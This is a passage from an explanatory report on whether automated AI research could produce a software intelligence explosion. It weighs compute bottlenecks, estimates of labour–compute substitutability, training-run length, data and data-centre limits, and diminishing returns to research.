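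They disagreed about how much today's experiments could be improved. One said that planning them nearly perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", and another said that random variation in results limits how well anyone can choose experiments. A third thought that a few experiments produce most of the value. If so, choosing better could matter a great deal. Eliminating coding errors would help large runs less than small ones, because teams usually find the errors in small tests first.

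Estimates varied most for the speedup from moving people and chips between projects, ranging from 5% to a factor of 10 to 100. The pessimists pointed out that companies already schedule their chips carefully. One researcher believed that large organisations waste much of their effort on poor communication and questionable projects, which copies of a single model might avoid.

Estimates for smaller tests varied similarly widely, from 5% to tenfold. One researcher warned that some methods work only in large models. Training on human feedback, which made chatbots helpful, might have done nothing for GPT-2 even though it worked for GPT-3. Comparing small models of several sizes would not reveal such a method, because no trend would appear until the models were large enough.

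The researchers' estimates for individual improvements don't multiply to their estimates of the overall speedup. Even the low ends of the third researcher's figures for bugs, design and smaller tests multiply to 40, twice the overall speedup that researcher expected. The fifth researcher's figures multiply to about 1.5 at most, far below the overall speedup of 3 to 10 that researcher expected. Some of the improvements overlap, and others, such as new ideas, weren't on the list. The researchers emphasised how uncertain they were. Forethought found all five through its own contacts and considers them most representative of people who expect fast progress.

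Part of the speedup the researchers imagined may already have happened. In 2024, small experiments typically had to wait for someone to write the code, and the researchers expected many more of these experiments once coding became fast. Agents now write most of the code at the leading companies, so adding research labour would save less coding time than it would have in 2024, and the supply of chips would matter more.

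## Whether more thinking can replace more experiments

When a company's chips are all busy, a million extra researchers can speed up progress only by learning more from each experiment or by needing fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution (σ) can measure how easily labour (L) can replace experiment compute (K), just as it measures how easily one kind of research work can replace another.

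### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists usually describe two inputs of this kind with a constant-elasticity formula:

pace = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ)

K and L are multiples of today's amounts, so today's pace is 1. The weight α is the importance of chips relative to labour. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). It is unrelated to the correlation between copies' errors, which is also written ρ.

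Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows. If ρ is −1, then L^ρ is 1/L, so a thousandfold increase in labour shrinks it to a thousandth. For any negative ρ, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and only the term for chips remains:

ceiling = [α × K^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ) = α^(1 ÷ ρ) × K

With equal weights (α = 0.5) and today's chips, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
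|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none |

At ρ = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as ρ gets close to 0 it turns into a simpler one, the Cobb-Douglas function:

pace = K^α × L^(1 − α)

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips, σ, is 1 (ρ = 0), adding labour can speed up progress without limit, even with a fixed number of chips. With equal weights on labour and chips, each hundredfold increase in labour makes progress ten times as fast. If σ is above 1 (ρ > 0), enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of chips.

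These ceilings are lower than the ones that apply when slow human work is the bottleneck. At σ = 0.5 and an even split, faster coding could multiply research output by up to four, because staff could move the time they saved to other tasks. When chips are the bottleneck, the limit is two, because researchers can't turn saved time into more chips.

The equal weights are only a convenient assumption, and the ceiling is sensitive to them. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget optimally, each input's weight equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If chips account for the other two-thirds, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

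The table also leaves out the losses from working in parallel. Whitfill and Wu include them by raising the whole expression to the power λ. At λ = 0.5, a ceiling of 32 becomes 5.7.

### Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses this kind of model to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Of the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in both experiment compute and software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter, though it can't show how far labour could replace them. If labour and experiments are complements, automated researchers could speed up progress only until they ran short of computing power, after which they would need more chips.

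Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing. An early version of a study by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval put the elasticity between labour and capital, such as machines and buildings, at 0.7. Epoch AI concluded that with an elasticity this low, a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

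The final version of the study, Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), makes the objection slightly stronger. Its range of 0.5 to 0.7 implies, at equal weights, a ceiling of two to five times today's pace. However, a ceiling on pace does not by itself limit the total improvement, because a company working five times as fast could still improve its software tenfold, and would do so sooner. To conclude from a fivefold ceiling that the total gain would be less than tenfold, Epoch AI must also assume that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough to offset the extra speed.

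Epoch AI calls its evidence low quality and accepts that σ in AI research could be 1 or more, but it still treats a software intelligence explosion as unlikely by default. The comparison with factories is a reasonable starting point without better evidence. But a factory's machines make the product, while a laboratory's experiments produce information, which a researcher can sometimes get from a smaller experiment or a calculation instead.

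### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson answered Epoch AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he described as a rough research note. One of his replies is that the argument extrapolates too far from the data. Economists often estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while full automation could change that ratio by a factor of thousands or millions.

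With equal weights in the formula, doubling labour makes progress 1.38 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0. The first value implies a ceiling of 5.7 and the second implies no ceiling, so a study would have to detect a difference of about 2% to distinguish them. Economists also chose the formula largely for its convenient mathematics, and nobody has tested it over such a range. These are good reasons to distrust Epoch AI's figure, but they give no reason to think the true ceiling is higher rather than lower.

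Davidson also notes that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. If a factory doubles its workforce without buying machines, the workers get in each other's way at first, but managers later find better ways to use them. Charles Jones has suggested that in the long run such reorganisation brings σ up to 1. Davidson thinks fast-thinking automated researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems plausible for scheduling and code, but less so for learning which small experiments to trust, because the researchers would have to check some of them against large ones, and the chips limit how fast those can run.

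The manufacturing data describe the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers may also become more capable. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If that is right, the gain from greater ability, even within the human range, would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4. But real companies employ a mixture of people, so the gain over today's pace would be smaller, and eight guesses are weak evidence.

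The strength of this reply depends on what better researchers do. If they only finish the same work sooner, they count as more labour and the ceiling stays where it is. If they choose more informative experiments, the effect is the same as adding chips, and the ceiling rises in proportion. Early stopping, fewer bugs and faster code might together give nine times as many results from the same chips, which would raise a ceiling of 5.7 to about 51. But part of that gain is labour replacing computing power, which σ is already supposed to measure, so counting the full gain would count that part twice.

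When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The supply of experiments would then grow along with the supply of researchers, even if the company bought no more chips. Davidson thinks this undermines the objection, which assumes that one essential input stays fixed.

Better algorithms also improve the company's largest models, which weakens this reply. A near-frontier experiment that uses 1% of the final run's computing power still uses 1% of it after A has doubled. If research depends on experiments of that relative size, the company can run no more of them than before.

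Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the computing power of the largest training runs. He adds that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. If growing numbers of researchers made up for the missing experiments, that would be evidence that more thinking can replace them. But some of that progress may have come from rising computing power, as Chan and colleagues also warn, and those gains would have continued even if research had slowed. The number of experiments each leading company could run on its own chips may also matter more than the world total.

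Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited, maximally capable researchers could not speed up progress even tenfold. If he is right, ρ cannot be below about −0.3 at equal weights. He also doubts that the maximum speedup is less than 30-fold, and a maximum of 30 or more would rule out any ρ below −0.2. He bases these judgments on conversations with AI researchers and on the many ways abundant labour could get more from each chip, few of which have equivalents in a washing-machine factory.

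Forethought's interviews offer some evidence about ρ. With 900 times as much labour, the formula gives a speedup of 4.8 at ρ = −0.4, 10 at −0.2 and 30 at 0. Only one of the five researchers expected a speedup above 10, so their answers fit −0.4 at least as well as anything between −0.2 and 0. Their answers may also be low because they were imagining copies no more skilled than today's staff and may have allowed for losses from working in parallel. Still, the answers give little support to the claim that low ceilings are implausible.

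Davidson's last argument is that a company needs only one way to improve AI that uses little computing power. If there are too few chips for experiments on new designs, researchers could work on better tools for existing models or on generating training data, and each kind of research has its own σ. Similarly, manufacturing output can move from plants that use more machines to plants that use more labour. Oberfield and Raval's estimate includes such moves and is still well below 1.

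### His range and his forecast

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He expects the exact value to make little difference early on, while labour is ten to a thousand times today's level. That is right at ten times today's labour, when progress would be 2.8 times as fast as today if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0. But at a thousand times, progress would be three times as fast with ρ at 0 as with ρ at −0.2. At 100,000 times, it would be about 20 times as fast as today if ρ is −0.2 and 316 times as fast if ρ is 0.

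He gives a 10% to 40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite a shortage of computing power, and calls these numbers very tentative. He defines such an explosion as effective training compute rising by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without any more hardware, so A has to rise at least 100,000-fold.

At the recent rate of a little over sixfold a year, that would take about six years. For it to happen in one year, progress would have to average more than six times its recent pace. A ceiling of 5.7 therefore rules out Davidson's explosion even if ideas get no harder to find, while a ceiling of 32 allows it. His forecast depends heavily on ρ being no lower than about −0.2, or on the weight of chips being no higher than a half.

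### An objection from the history of spending

The formula treats labour and chips alike, so it also caps what a fixed staff can achieve with extra chips. A commenter on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* estimated that the computing power available for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the number of researchers by only three or four. If ρ were −0.4 throughout, either extra staff would have achieved almost nothing in the early years, when chips were scarce, or extra chips would achieve almost nothing now.

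The commenter added that if chips and staff are poor substitutes for each other, companies would spend a shrinking share of their money on chips as chips get cheaper relative to staff, which AI companies have plainly not done.

This objection is strong against the simplest version of the model. It is much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because those have become more expensive as training runs have grown. In that case, cheaper chips would not be a reason to expect a smaller computing budget.

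### What Whitfill and Wu found

Whitfill and Wu used spending to estimate σ for AI research directly. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research they want to do. The mix should then follow this rule:

ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 2, a company will use 100 times as much of it per researcher and spend ten times as much on it. If σ is 0.5, the company will use only about three times as much and its spending per researcher will fall by two-thirds.

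Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, or 27 company-years. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts where possible and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites, and computing prices from chip rental rates. They assumed that AI systems did none of the research before 2025.

Their first model has two inputs, labour and computing power, and gives a σ of 2.58. If that estimate is right, labour can substitute for computing power well enough that a shortage of chips could not cap progress.

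Their second model replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is K ÷ (f × T). T is the computing power the company uses to train its models, and f is the fraction of T that each experiment needs. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

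The two results differ because the price of computing and the price of a near-frontier experiment moved in opposite directions. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies devoted more of their spending to it, as we would expect if it is a good substitute for labour. But training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. If the price of computing falls tenfold while the largest run grows a hundredfold, an experiment with 1% of that run's computing power costs ten times as much as before. Measured by the price of these experiments, companies devoted more of their spending to something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that labour was not a good substitute for it.

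Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and a different way of calculating the price of computing.

| Version | σ, computing power as the input | σ, near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different price of computing | 0.89 | −0.13 |

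They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies complements rather than substitutes, though the margin of error includes 1. At equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling at roughly 300 times today's pace, so even this result would not worry Davidson much.

If computing power alone were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not change σ. It changes σ enormously, which favours the second model. However, wages, chip prices, staff numbers and training runs all changed over the same few years, and 27 observations are too few to separate their effects with any confidence. Whitfill and Wu also treat all labour as equal in quality, so their estimates can't settle whether Davidson is right about smarter researchers.

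If σ is below 1, they find that progress can explode only under conditions where it could also explode with a constant human staff, and they consider those conditions fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. But their second model treats f as fixed. If automated researchers could get equally good answers from experiments a tenth as large, the company could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips, even with no substitution in the model's sense. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how small an informative experiment can be.

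### The fixed ratio of research to training

Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for experiments each year. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that 1:3 ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending in the same year gives a ratio of more than 9:1, about 28 times as high.

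Much of the gap comes from different definitions of training. The press report's training figure seems to include much more than the final runs of released models, which are all that Epoch AI counted. Whitfill and Wu estimated experiment compute as a third of the computing power used to train known models. Their definition of training is much closer to Epoch AI's narrow one, so they probably underestimated experiment compute at OpenAI by a large factor.

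If the true figure were 28 times Whitfill and Wu's at every company in every year, only the constant in the equation would change, and σ would stay the same. The estimate is wrong if the ratio changed over time, as it did at the Allen Institute for AI, where it rose from about 1:1 for earlier models to 4.6:1 for Olmo 3. If the leading companies had a similar rise while computing was getting cheaper, experiment compute per researcher grew faster than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and the σ in their first model should be even higher.

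The fixed ratio causes a deeper problem for both models. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the first model measures how training compute per employee responded to prices. Companies had commercial reasons, unrelated to replacing researchers, to train larger AI models, and these reasons may largely explain the high σ.

In the second model, a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The calculation is supposed to show how companies trade experiments against staff, but it therefore includes no case of a company running more or fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". Neither estimate is strong enough evidence to change anyone's view much.

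### How to measure σ

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. The uncertainty has led some researchers to set the question aside. Tadepalli, for example, leaves experiment compute out of the model but notes that it could be a strong complement to labour. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the existing data are too weak and that targeted experiments are the best way forward.

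The best evidence would come from a company that gave its research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compared their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the number of AI agents instead of the number of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. The first two answers would indicate the weights on labour and computing power, and the third would indicate how much efficiency a laboratory loses as it grows.

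However, the survey would provide little evidence about σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers makes progress 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 1.41 times as fast if σ is 1, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times the labour, progress is just under 2 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 10 times as fast if σ is 1. A trial with agents could affordably vary labour that much, so it is the most promising of the three.

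Such a trial would need capable agents, because weaker ones might run out of improvements they could find, as METR's did on NanoGPT. Researchers could mistake that for a shortage of experiments and estimate too low a σ for the period after full automation. They could check by also giving some teams more computing power. If that didn't help either, the agents were short of ideas.

A trial with small AI models also couldn't show whether research needs larger experiments as the largest AI models grow, a point on which Whitfill and Wu's two models differ. To find out, companies would have to compare past predictions from small experiments with the results of their final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much computing power they use for experiments in each area and how that changes over time. Those figures would also replace the assumed ratio of 1:3.

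Companies' recent spending could provide another test, because agents are now making research labour cheaper. The share of a company's research budget that goes to labour, counting both salaries and the computing power that runs its agents, should fall if labour and experiments are complements and rise if they are substitutes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't have been more than 1% at the start, and some of the growth must have come from agents becoming good enough to be worth running. Without the salaries and the later figures, it isn't possible to tell whether labour's total share has risen or fallen.

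## Training time, data, chips and power

Even if automated researchers could learn all they needed from small experiments, most of their discoveries would be of little use until the company trained a new model, and a large training run takes about three months.

### Why a run takes so long

Training adjusts a model in a long series of steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and the chips calculate how to change each parameter. The next step can't start until those changes are made, because it runs the next batch through the adjusted model.

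Training a model on 5 × 10¹³ tokens in batches of 50 million takes a million steps, or about eight seconds per step in a 90-day run. With ten times as many chips, a company could try to finish in nine days, either by cutting each step to under a second or by using batches ten times as large and taking a tenth as many steps. But the chips have to exchange results at every step, which limits how short a step can be, and beyond a certain size, larger batches barely improve each update to the model.

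Runs have in fact been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects companies to stop at around nine months, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. If a company has to finish by a fixed date, and the effective compute it gets per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, the best length is:

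best run length = 1 ÷ g

If A triples every year and chips give 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar each year, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4 a year. The best length for a training run is then 8.6 months. If automated researchers made A grow ten times as fast, the best length would be about one month.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compares this theory with past runs. Nearly all the upper limits the theory predicts fit the data, but the data do not support its account of how developers choose the length of a run. The formula is probably more useful for working out how long a run should last than for predicting how long companies will train.

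### What a shorter run costs

A company that trains one model after another in three-month runs gets at most four generations a year. If its researchers double A every month, each model's methods are one-eighth as efficient as the newest ones by the time its training ends. The company could instead start a run every month, with a third of its chips on each. That would give it 12 models a year, but each would get a third of the training compute, and its methods would still be three months old when training ended.

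Shorter runs produce more up-to-date models, but on the same chips they use less training compute. The last two columns of the table show how long improvements in A would take to make up for the lost compute, first at the recent pace, with A doubling every four and a half months, and then at ten times that pace.

| Run length | Runs per year | Training compute | Time to make up the loss | At ten times the pace |
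|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4 | 1 | none | none |
| 30 days | 12 | 1/3 | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 9 days | 40 | 1/10 | 15 months | 6 weeks |
| 1 day | 365 | 1/90 | 29 months | 3 months |

At the recent pace, nine-day runs would set the company back more than a year. At ten times the pace, researchers could work on better methods for 89 days, train for one day, and end up with a model about as good as if they had trained for all 90.

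### Ways round retraining

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect training time to delay but not prevent a software intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they suggest dividing each gain in efficiency between speed and capability. If two-month runs become 30 times as efficient, a company could cut them to a third of their length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. As long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training will delay progress less and less.

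Researchers can also improve an existing model by writing better prompts, training it briefly on a particular skill, or building better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised performance in a particular area as much as using five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using 100 times would. These methods could sustain progress between large training runs, but Forethought expects them to bring diminishing returns eventually, after which training time would again limit the pace of progress.

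Davidson estimated the delay in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His median assumption is that without retraining, A must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company must also halve its training time, which takes one more doubling of A. The pace of progress therefore doubles after about six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

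His spreadsheet model gives much longer delays. It starts with A doubling roughly every month and calculates when capabilities would become infinite. Real progress would reach some limit first, so the results are useful mainly for comparison.

| Doublings of A needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With 100-day runs at first | With 30-day runs at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
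| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The 20% estimate assumes companies have already shortened their training runs as progress sped up, while the spreadsheet assumes full automation arrives when runs are still long. The delay therefore depends on how suddenly full automation arrives.

Even the spreadsheet may be optimistic. In it, the company can keep training one model, so work done with older methods keeps its value. But a new design often can't use an old model's parameters, and the company would then have to restart training from scratch. Davidson also assumes that enough of the training can happen in parallel, and says retraining could cause a much longer delay if it can't. His results are a good reason to doubt an explosion that takes only weeks, but they cast little doubt on one that takes a year or two.

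### Data that a machine can't check

Automated researchers could produce huge amounts of some kinds of training data. If a million of them each wrote one programming problem an hour, along with tests for the answer, they would write 24 million a day. They could do the same in mathematics when a program can check the proofs. Forethought expects AI companies to be able to generate all the data they need to automate their own research, partly because they can record how their staff work.

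Other data has to come from outside the computer. People have to say whether an explanation helped them, unless the company trusts another model to guess. An agent managing a shop takes a year to produce one full-year result. If each round of biology experiments takes two weeks and depends on the results of the last, a laboratory can complete at most 26 rounds a year. More laboratories could test more ideas in each round, but they couldn't fit in more rounds. Simulations would help only where researchers already understand the biology well enough to trust the results.

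How much this slows AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think better filtering of internet text gives a one-time gain, while the tasks used in later training could keep improving, and AI could design many of them. They also cite Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the same data. If so, data may never become a serious limit. Companies publish almost nothing about their spending on data, so it is hard to tell who is right.

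### Narrow and broad capabilities

If data is plentiful only where machines can check the answers, AI could become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues divide capabilities into narrow ones, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter for the wider economy but don't feed back into AI research.

Some invented numbers show how their condition for acceleration works. Suppose a 1% rise in A directly increases the amount researchers add to A each year by 0.2%. It also raises narrow capability by 2%, and each 1% of narrow capability increases the yearly addition by 0.5%. The total effect is:

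0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2

Since this sum is more than 1, the yearly addition to A grows faster than A itself, and progress accelerates. The sum doesn't include broad capability, which also accelerates only if gains in A keep carrying over to other kinds of work. If each 1% rise in A makes broad capability 0.4% less responsive to further gains, the sum for broad capability is only 0.8, so it doesn't accelerate even though A does.

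This could happen after full automation, which requires good judgement about AI research but not about medicine or running a shop. People outside the company would still notice the results, since a system that is very good at improving algorithms would probably also be very good at mathematics and software. Cunningham and colleagues add that narrow systems might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while in use. Either discovery would make scarce data much less of a problem and could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

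Before full automation, the same unevenness could produce short bursts of progress within AI research. Suppose training involves two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, A would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt", and expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster.

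### Chips, data centres and power

More chips would let a company run more experiments and shorten training without giving up training compute. They might also be necessary for using what its researchers discover. To illustrate an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues use this formula, where T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. This would fit Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the most valuable past improvements worked best at large scale. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found so many such improvements because they knew larger computers were coming. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit the chips they have.

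The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Training compute for the leading language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate, partly because training runs became longer. Run length has been growing 1.4-fold a year. If it stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow only 3.6-fold a year.

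The largest data centres take years to build. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that sites designed to use a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear power plant, take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, based on those tracked by Epoch AI. SpaceXAI was aiming to bring Colossus 2 to that size in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). After the roof is finished, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days to fit out the building and to install and connect the computers.

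Getting power to a data centre often takes longer than building it. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, gives 18 to 24 months to build the shell of a typical American data centre, but an average wait of four years for power. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, warns that more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data centre. Automated researchers could design a better building or find a better site, but they couldn't make a utility connect it immediately.

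They would also need the money and permission to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that spending by five of the largest builders was on track to overtake the cash from their businesses by the third quarter. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

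According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would reach about five million in January 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI expected by then, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. Another company could still build a larger one, but because sites take so long to build, automated researchers that first appeared in 2027 would have little influence on which sites opened in early 2028.

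### The two hardware loops

As well as making better use of chips, AI could eventually speed up their supply. Forethought describes two feedback loops that would do this. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them, and the new chips run more capable AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips to run more AI and robots.

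| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it can accelerate on its own | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude, using energy available on Earth |

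Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the percentages ignore regulation and conflict. The slower loops have better odds because each doubling of effort in hardware research has historically given about five doublings of computing power per dollar. And if robots could build everything needed to make more robots and chips, doubling the number of robots could double output, unless raw materials ran short.

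A factory can often start making a new chip design straight away, but an improvement to the machines that print circuits onto silicon takes longer because someone has to build and install the new machines first. The factory then has to process the silicon, join the processors to memory and test the finished chips.

Suppose a company's chip fleet triples every year, and its automated researchers immediately design a chip that is twice as powerful. If the first of the new chips arrive after nine months, only the last three months' deliveries provide twice the computing power. At the end of the year, the company has about 24% more computing power than it would have had with the old design. At the recent pace, A would rise sixfold over the same year.

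AI companies will also probably automate chip research after they automate their own research. Specialists outside these companies pass much of the knowledge to one another, and many of the experiments are physical. Automating chip production would require advanced robots. One of Forethought's scenarios is therefore a burst of software progress that slows after about three orders of magnitude, followed by a slower acceleration as chips and factories improve.

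### What slower growth in computing power would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much AI progress would slow if companies could no longer increase their computing power so quickly. They assumed that progress in algorithms depends on experiment compute (K) and not on research labour (L). Over time, this gives:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of K

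Here λ measures how strongly research responds to more experiment compute, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If training compute grows at the same rate as K, the time horizon of AI models grows in proportion to computing power. Halving the growth rate of computing power then halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which growth in computing power slows after about 2028. Models would then reach 50% reliability on month-long software tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the 2019–2025 trend continued. They would reach 80% reliability seven years later than on that trend.

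As a partial check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose fairly steadily as training compute increased by about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it isn't evidence that labour makes no difference to algorithms.

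The forecast dates already look too late. The forecast started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. METR's November 2026 figure is a doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. In the data Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's computing power and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so under their rule computing power would also have to grow about tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. METR has changed its tasks, and new chips take time to affect released models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something besides computing power has sped up progress.

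The assumption about labour also rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. If labour has no effect, a million automated researchers are no better than none. Whitfill and colleagues sketch an alternative in which labour and experiment compute can replace each other with an elasticity (σ) of 1:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × [α × growth rate of K + (1 − α) × growth rate of L]

Suppose computing power (K) and labour (L) have equal weights and had each been tripling every year. If growth in K then slowed to 1.7-fold a year, L would have to grow 5.3-fold a year to keep A growing at the same rate. A company could probably manage that for a while after full automation by moving chips from other uses and reducing the computing power each automated researcher needs. If σ is below 1, the extra labour would make up for less and less of the missing computing power.

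## Ideas that get harder to find

With a fixed set of chips, progress after full automation could keep accelerating or fade, depending on whether the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with invented numbers in their report for Forethought. In their example, one automated researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

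If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half, and every later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Even an infinite number of these doublings would fit into eight months. Growth is steady only if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

### The growth model after full automation

In Jones's growth model, where the growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ ÷ A^β, the outcome depends on two exponents: λ for parallel work and β for the rising difficulty of finding improvements. Since L rises in proportion to A after full automation, A can replace L in the formula:

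growth rate of A = constant × A^λ ÷ A^β = constant × A^(λ − β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research, r, are λ ÷ β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

Researchers can estimate r before full automation. If A and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort. An r of 2 means A doubles twice each time cumulative research effort doubles.

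The value of r shows whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β − λ). With λ at 1 and β at 2/3, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1/3, each doubling takes only 11% less, although r is 1.5 in both cases.

### One example with three assumptions about experiments

Suppose λ = 0.5, β = 1/3, and the first doubling of A after full automation takes a month. If research needs only labour, r is 1.5 and progress accelerates.

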